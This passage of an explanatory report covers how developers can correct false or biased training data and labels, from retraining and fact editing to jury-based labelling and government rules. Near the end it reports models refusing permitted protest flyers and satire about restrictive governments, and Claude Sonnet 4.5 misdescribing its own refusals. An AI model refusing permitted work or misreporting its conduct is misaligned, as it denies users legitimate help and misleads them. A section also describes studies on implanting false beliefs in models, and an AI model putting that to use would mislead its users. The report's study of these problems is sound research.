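The record of earlier edits had also become unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, many edits once marked "accepted" appeared as "rejected", even where the article seemed to include the change. A developer relying on that log for provenance would wrongly conclude that Grok had rejected corrections it had made. Editing resumed in late September, and a redesigned version 0.3 followed, according to ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026).

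xAI has carried out part of the rewriting with Grokipedia, but there is no public evidence that it has trained any model on the result. According to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company's crawler collected public web pages from January 2024 to June 2026, a period that includes Grokipedia's first eight months. The summary lists categories of website but doesn't name the sites. In August the company, now called SpaceXAI, published a revised summary for Grok 4.6, which lists synthetic data from its own models, including Grok 4.3 (SpaceXAI, 2026). Neither summary mentions Grokipedia or rules out its use.

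Other companies' chatbots cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson point to an analysis by the marketing firm Ahrefs that found about 356,000 citations of it in AI systems' answers, compared with 25 million for Wikipedia. These citations show that chatbots retrieve Grokipedia's pages, but not that they were trained on them.

### Further training on corrected answers

Developers can also try to correct a finished model by training it further. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original censored. Its experts identified about 300 censored topics. The company collected about 40,000 prompts in several languages, prepared factual answers with reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on them. Perplexity reported that the new model answered sensitive questions without evasion and did about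 as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues independently tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. Their method writes the opening words of the model's reply, lets the model continue, and uses the continuations to find topics that it refuses to discuss. Refusals that matched the Chinese government's line were absent in the ordinary version but reappeared in a quantized copy, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory.

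Rounding could explain why compressing a repaired model can undo the repair. Fine-tuning often moves a parameter only slightly, say from 0.41 to 0.44, and a copy that keeps one decimal place stores both as 0.4. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports a similar effect in models trained to forget particular material, which retained an average of 21% of that material at full precision and 83% after compression to four bits per parameter. Developers should therefore test a repaired model in every form people will run.

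Retraining DeepSeek-R1 to produce R1 1776 was probably easy in one respect, because censored Chinese models often still contain the facts they leave out of their answers. A model trained only on the false account needs new information, and a few thousand corrected answers may change its replies to those questions without changing much else.

### Editing a single fact

Fact editing changes a few of a model's parameters directly. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of the model's middle layers as a store of facts. When the model processes a subject, such as "the Katyn massacre", earlier layers produce a list of numbers $k$, called the key. The matrix turns the key into another list, $Wk$, which helps determine the model's output about the subject.

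To change the fact, the method finds a list $v$ that would lead the model to name the Soviet secret police, then replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

where $C$ records how the keys for ordinary text usually vary. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, so the layer now produces the new output for this subject. The matrix $C$ directs the change away from common keys, to disturb other facts as little as possible.

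That precision also limits the edit. A question about what the Soviet secret police did in the spring of 1940 has a different subject and therefore a different key, so the model may leave Katyn out of its answer. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that editing methods did not consistently change related answers, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

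Even edited models' direct answers are less reliable than early results suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that edits succeeded in 38.5% of cases under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. Those evaluations gave the model the correct preceding words as it answered, so one wrong word could not lead to others. When the team made edits one after another, the methods broke down by the thousandth edit.

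Slocum, Minder and colleagues compared prompting, editing and further training as ways to put false facts into models in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They tested whether the models used the facts in related problems, such as rough estimates several steps removed, and whether they kept to them when challenged or told to examine their own answers. They also used probes to see whether the activations for an implanted fact resembled those for genuine knowledge. Prompting and editing implanted the facts only shallowly. Facts implanted by training on many machine-written documents that took them for granted often passed the tests, though facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

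The facts implanted in that study were false, so its results are only indirect evidence of how well the techniques would implant true corrections. A true correction may be easier to implant if it agrees with what else the model has learned, such as the dates of the last diaries found at Katyn. The study shows that the best of these techniques can implant a falsehood, so success in these tests is no evidence that the new answer is right.

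### Undoing bad data when only part of it is known

Each repair described so far requires someone to write the correct answer. Corrective unlearning instead starts from a sample of bad training examples and tries to remove the effect of all the others like them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues defined the problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). Earlier work on unlearning mostly concerned privacy, where a person asks a company to remove known records. Retraining without those records solves that problem completely, but it takes a lot of computation.

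Retraining can fail to correct a false claim because undetected copies remain in the corpus. Suppose 1,000 documents give the false Soviet account of Katyn and 100 give the correct one. A model that matches those frequencies gives the Soviet account a probability of 91%. If an auditor finds and deletes 500 of the false documents, retraining lowers that probability only to 83%. The auditor would have to delete more than 900 to make the correct account more likely than the Soviet one.

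Goel, Prabhu and colleagues saw this pattern in image classifiers. Most methods, including retraining, worked only if someone had identified most of the manipulated images. Selective synaptic dampening was the partial exception. It estimates how much each parameter matters to the flagged examples and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the parameters that matter disproportionately to the flagged ones. Undetected examples of the same kind probably rely on the same parameters, so their effect should shrink too.

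This worked with a small flagged sample when the manipulation was a visual mark that triggered a wrong label. It did not repair models trained on images whose labels had been swapped between two classes. False official claims are more like the swapped labels, because the parameters that store a false account of Katyn probably also store much of the model's other information about the war.

### Comparing the repairs with retraining

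Training TildeOpen took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. When Bergmanis and colleagues later fine-tuned it for translation, they used about 470 million tokens, or 0.02% of the number used in the original training. If each token used the same amount of computing, the fine-tuning took roughly 350 GPU-hours. A correction of similar size would take thousands of times less computing than retraining, though people would still have to check the answers.

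| Repair | Cost | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a corrected corpus | Highest | Every claim that the corpus correction covered | Best, but copies left in the corpus still teach the claim |
| Training on corrected answers | Low, plus the work of checking answers | Mainly the chosen topics | Compression can bring old answers back |
| Training on documents that assume the correct fact | Low, plus the work of producing and checking documents | The fact and many of its consequences | Often survives challenge, but weaker if the fact conflicts with basic knowledge |
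| Editing a single fact | Lowest per fact | Mainly direct questions about the subject | Often fails in free answers and after many edits |
| Corrective unlearning | Usually much less than retraining | Possibly undetected copies as well | Uncertain for false claims in language models |

A repair to a finished model applies only to that model. If the developer pretrains its next model on the same corpus, that model will learn the false claim again. Deleting or correcting the documents that contain the claim helps every later model, provided that new crawls go through the same process. A developer who finds a false claim shortly after a release could train the current model on documents that assume the correct fact, and correct the corpus before the next pretraining run.

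## Who decides the corrected label when a claim is contested?

A developer needs the right answer before correcting a corpus or a model. The archives provide it for Katyn, but nobody yet knows the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19. In June 2025, 27 experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that most published evidence points to an animal source. According to Health Policy Watch's *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2 But Findings Inconclusive*, the group could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because of large gaps in the data from China. If a dataset labels the sentence "The virus escaped from a laboratory" true or false, someone has to choose that label or replace it with something else.

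Developers can defer to recognised experts, follow a majority, keep the disagreement in the label, or record who asserts the claim without ruling on it.

### Deferring to experts

Experts examine evidence that ordinary annotators never see, and they publish reasoning that others can check. Few people would want a poll to decide how to read a medical scan. But on a disputed subject, the choice of experts can determine the answer. Auditors of Grokipedia faced this problem when they judged its sources by Wikipedia's ratings, which Musk considers biased.

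Fact-checkers are a good test of deference because datasets of political statements often use their verdicts as labels. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only one statement in ten had a verdict from both. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False".

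A larger comparison was more reassuring. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), Lee, Xiong and colleagues collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, and found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of these claims (69.6%). The team then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
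|---|---|
| The rating scales differ (Snopes also uses labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam") | 98 |
| The fact-checkers emphasised different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes could not debunk the claim, but PolitiFact did | 13 |
| The verdicts conflicted | 1 |

The one real conflict was over a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose citizenship and face deportation. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to mean any American.

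The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they sampled different claims. Lim used statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election, and politicians often choose ambiguous words. Snopes also checks rumours and hoaxes, which tend to be plainly true or false. Lim's sample was also small, at 77 overlapping claims according to Lee and colleagues' *Appendix C*. The studies counted disagreement differently too. Lim measured how consistently the organisations rated each claim, whereas Lee and colleagues set aside every difference that had an innocent explanation. Before that adjustment, the fact-checkers they studied also gave different ratings to three claims in ten.

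Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) support this explanation in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*. They compared PolitiFact's verdicts on Donald Trump's statements as president with the Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading ones. The two organisations' deceptiveness ratings had a correlation of only 0.45. But of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, just one appeared in the Post's database. Because the database lists no true statements, the comparison could miss some disagreements. The database lacked 116 of the 513 statements that PolitiFact had faulted, and the Post may have checked some of those and judged them true.

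Fact-checkers can therefore supply a reliable true-or-false label for a clear factual claim, but a score on a six-point scale depends on which fact-checker gave it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they read one another's work. In one matched case, PolitiFact cited Snopes's earlier article. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to label. True and mostly true claims made up 28.65% of Snopes's articles and 10.95% of PolitiFact's, so a model trained only on PolitiFact might learn to label nearly every claim false.

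### Following a majority

With a majority vote, the developer doesn't have to choose experts, which helps when many people distrust the obvious candidates. The best evidence for this approach is the crowd study mentioned earlier, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), in which ordinary readers matched professional fact-checkers. In the study, 1,128 Americans rated 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. The researchers formed small, politically balanced crowds, partly to answer the charge that fact-checkers lean left.

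Choosing which groups to balance means deciding whose opinion counts. A crowd split evenly between American liberals and conservatives could give a different answer on the virus's origin than a crowd split between Americans and Chinese, and neither split is based on who knows more about viruses.

If annotators settle a contested label by vote, the result reflects the views of whoever took the job. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) calculated that White people made up 74% of the people behind the labels in a large dataset of social media comments. A standard classifier trained on that dataset predicted Black annotators' ratings less accurately than those of Asian or White annotators, so it was less reliable at identifying what Black users would find abusive.

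### Keeping the disagreement in the label

The simplest way to preserve disagreement among annotators is to record the percentage who chose a label, such as "60% of annotators called this comment toxic". A model can learn to predict such percentages. But Gordon and colleagues object that a percentage shows how many people disagree but not who they are, and that a moderator still has to remove the comment or leave it up. Their method, jury learning, requires the developer to state whose judgment should decide.

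They used 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The dataset also recorded the raters' gender, race, politics and other characteristics. The method has four steps:

1. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by characteristic, such as six women and six men.
2. A model predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. It combines the text with what it has learned about that annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.
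3. The system draws matching annotators at random to fill the seats and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the study, and takes the median of the averages. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 0.6 for annotators in one group and 1.6 for those in another. A jury with nine members of the first group and three of the second gives $(9 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 1.6)/12 = 0.85$, so the comment stays up. A jury with six of each gives 1.1, so the comment comes down. The software can also search for the smallest change that would reverse a verdict. Here, that change is moving two seats from the first group to the second, which makes the split seven to five and raises the average to 1.02.

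The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version that used only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning how individuals differ from their groups. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly divisive ones. These differences don't show that the juries' verdicts were better, because no independent answer exists to compare them with.

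The person who picks a jury can also bias it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose racist jurors or use the jury to escape blame for a decision. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people affected by the verdicts can object. The jurors never see or discuss the new comment. The dataset has to hold private details about the jurors.

The researchers tested the method only on toxicity, where the label should largely record people's reactions. They suggest that it could also help with misinformation and medical diagnosis, but it suits factual claims less well. A jury of six Americans and six Chinese people would show what each group believes about the virus, and changing the jurors would change the verdict without any new evidence. Choosing virologists as jurors would make more sense, but that would mean deferring to experts again.

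### Recording who asserts the claim

A label that attributes a claim to its source, such as one that records what the Soviet government said about Katyn, can stay true whichever side is right. Attribution also suits decisions by companies, which can change much faster than the evidence does.

In February 2021 Facebook said it would remove posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. It said it had consulted the WHO and other health organisations, and that they had "debunked" the claim (FOX 7 Austin, *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*). On 26 May, 107 days after that announcement, the company stopped removing such posts. In a note added to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), it gave the reason as "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19".

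A misinformation dataset built from Facebook's decisions could therefore contain a post from April labelled "false" and an identical one from June labelled "acceptable". Confident learning might flag one of them as an error, even though both labels correctly record the policy on the day. The reversal shows only that Facebook no longer treated the question as closed, not that the virus was man-made. A fuller record would prevent both the mistaken flag and the misreading of the reversal.

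| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The virus that causes COVID-19 was man-made or manufactured. |
| Source of the label | Facebook, citing the WHO and other health organisations |
| Date | Removal announced on 8 February 2021; ended on 26 May 2021 |
| Status | Not established. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group left the virus's origin open and said most published evidence favoured an animal source. |
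| Dissent | The CIA and the US Energy Department (both with low confidence) and a former FBI director favour a laboratory origin. China denies a leak. |

The last two fields need care, because a laboratory leak is a different claim from manufacture. A natural virus can escape from a laboratory, so the agencies' view, as Fortune (2025) reports it, does not imply that the virus was manufactured. A careful dataset would give the leak its own record and link the two. The WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses "must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025). FOX 10 Phoenix's *WHO experts issue final report on COVID-19's origin* reports that the expert group was divided, with one member resigning and three others asking to have their names removed. The remaining 23 summarised their findings in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature* in 2026.

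Attribution also has drawbacks. A list of who said what can be a way to avoid answering a user who asks where the virus came from. It can also make a weak position look stronger than it is. Listing the Soviet denial as "dissent" beside the archival evidence, for example, would make Soviet responsibility for the Katyn massacre look like an open question. Someone still has to fill in the status field and decide which dissenters belong in the record, though readers can see and challenge those decisions.

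The method for choosing a corrected label should depend on the kind of disagreement. If experts agree on a test that settles the question, their answer should be the label. If the label is meant to record people's reactions, as with offensive comments, a jury whose makeup is published is better than a majority vote among annotators whose makeup hasn't been examined. If the evidence hasn't settled a factual claim, the developer should keep a record of who made the claim, when they made it, and the state of the evidence.

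### What governments require

Governments in the European Union, China and the United States have written or proposed rules that affect what counts as a correct label, so developers are not always free to choose the label.

| Rule | Applies to | What it demands | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | Accuracy for the system's purpose, and action against discriminatory bias | Usually the developer first, then national authorities |
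| China's Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Services offered to the public in China | Accuracy, and agreement with the state on political subjects | The developer, then the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| US Executive Order 14319 (July 2025) | Language models bought by federal agencies | Accuracy and political neutrality | The agency that buys the model |
| FTC policy statement (proposed July 2026) | Companies that sell AI in the United States | Accuracy, or disclosure of deliberate departures from it | The Federal Trade Commission, subject to the courts |

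Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training data to be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" for the intended purpose. It explicitly covers annotation and labelling, and it requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The maker of a health tool would therefore have to state whether its label records medical need or spending. The article does not settle who is right about a contested political claim, and it covers general chatbots only if they are part of a high-risk system.

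Article 10 of the Act requires developers to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but Ceccon and colleagues point out that it does not define how to do this. Their experiments, described earlier, suggest starting with the labels rather than the size of each group. Article 10 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal would also let more developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. The date that applies to each developer can be found in the Act's current consolidated text.

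China's Interim Measures require developers to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data, write clear annotation rules, train their annotators and check samples of the labels. These requirements are sensible on their own, but the same measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. An annotator labeling claims about the Tiananmen Square protests can't easily satisfy both sets of requirements.

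In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told developers not to collect text from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes violations of those values. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The state thus decides which answers count as correct on political subjects and supervises the companies that must follow them.

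The US order of July 2025 sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so the government takes a side in a political dispute in how it defines neutrality.

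In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts and to obtain documents such as model cards, which describe how a model works and its limits. Agencies must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies therefore judge compliance mainly from vendors' documents and users' complaints, without inspecting the training labels.

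The FTC's proposal would apply to much more than government purchases. The commission enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, and it argues that steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can deceive them, because AI companies have marketed their products as giving the most reliable answer possible (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, 2026). The proposal follows a December 2025 presidential order, which Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) describes as partly a response to state laws. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's AI law appears to force companies to alter their models' output for ideological reasons, and that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict.

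BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* quotes the proposal's warning about a developer who distorts answers to correct "historical injustices in the facts", and notes that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. The warning could matter for label correction. Adjusting arrest labels for uneven policing makes them a worse record of arrests but possibly a better record of offending. Whether that counts as distortion depends on what the labels are meant to measure, so the developer should publish both that target and the adjustment. According to the media advocacy group Free Press (2026), the proposal also separates deliberate design choices from technical errors such as hallucinations. Correcting a biased label could therefore expose a company to more legal risk than leaving it alone.

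Free Press objects that the FTC isn't equipped to determine what is true and that the First Amendment forbids it to try. The Washington Legal Foundation, which usually argues for free markets, agrees, and warns against a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The objection is strongest for contested claims, where the FTC would have to choose a reference answer before accusing anyone of suppressing that answer.

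### Chatbots that decline to criticise governments

A government's preferences can also affect chatbots where its laws don't apply. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies for this effect in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, researchers sent seven kinds of request in English from Australia and collected 13,524 answers. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that generally don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

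The models refused 14% of requests for protest flyers or satirical poems about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince.

The gap did not extend to every kind of request. The models refused to give political opinions 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused nearly all requests involving violence. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 such answers about restrictive governments and 12% of the 145 about permissive ones. Many of these answers therefore seem to reflect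 concern for the protester more than approval of the government.

The Board could not tell which of several possible causes was responsible: biases in the training text, later training that teaches models what to avoid, or deliberate restrictions by companies worried about legal liability. The models' own explanations don't resolve this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said that it would not make such material about any political leader, although it had done so for others. The language of the questions can't explain the gap, because the Board asked in English, as ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) notes, whereas Waight and colleagues compared languages.

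Taiwan is an exception because it has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. A model that only applied each place's speech laws would not produce that result. The models may instead have learned to treat subjects sensitive to Beijing as risky, though one case is weak evidence.

In *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), Calvert contrasts these measured refusals with the FTC's speculative account of companies that secretly distort answers. The Board's evidence is more concrete, but it doesn't fully support the claim that the models extend foreign censorship to Australia. The flyer request began "There is a protest in" the country concerned and didn't say that the user was in Australia. A model could reasonably have responded as if the user were in Bangkok and might go to prison for handing out the flyer. Concern for the user's safety doesn't easily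 explain the refusals to write poems, since those requests mentioned no protest, but the models refused flyers more often. Repeating the flyer requests with the words "I live in Brisbane, and the protest is here" would show how much of the gap remains when the user faces no such danger.
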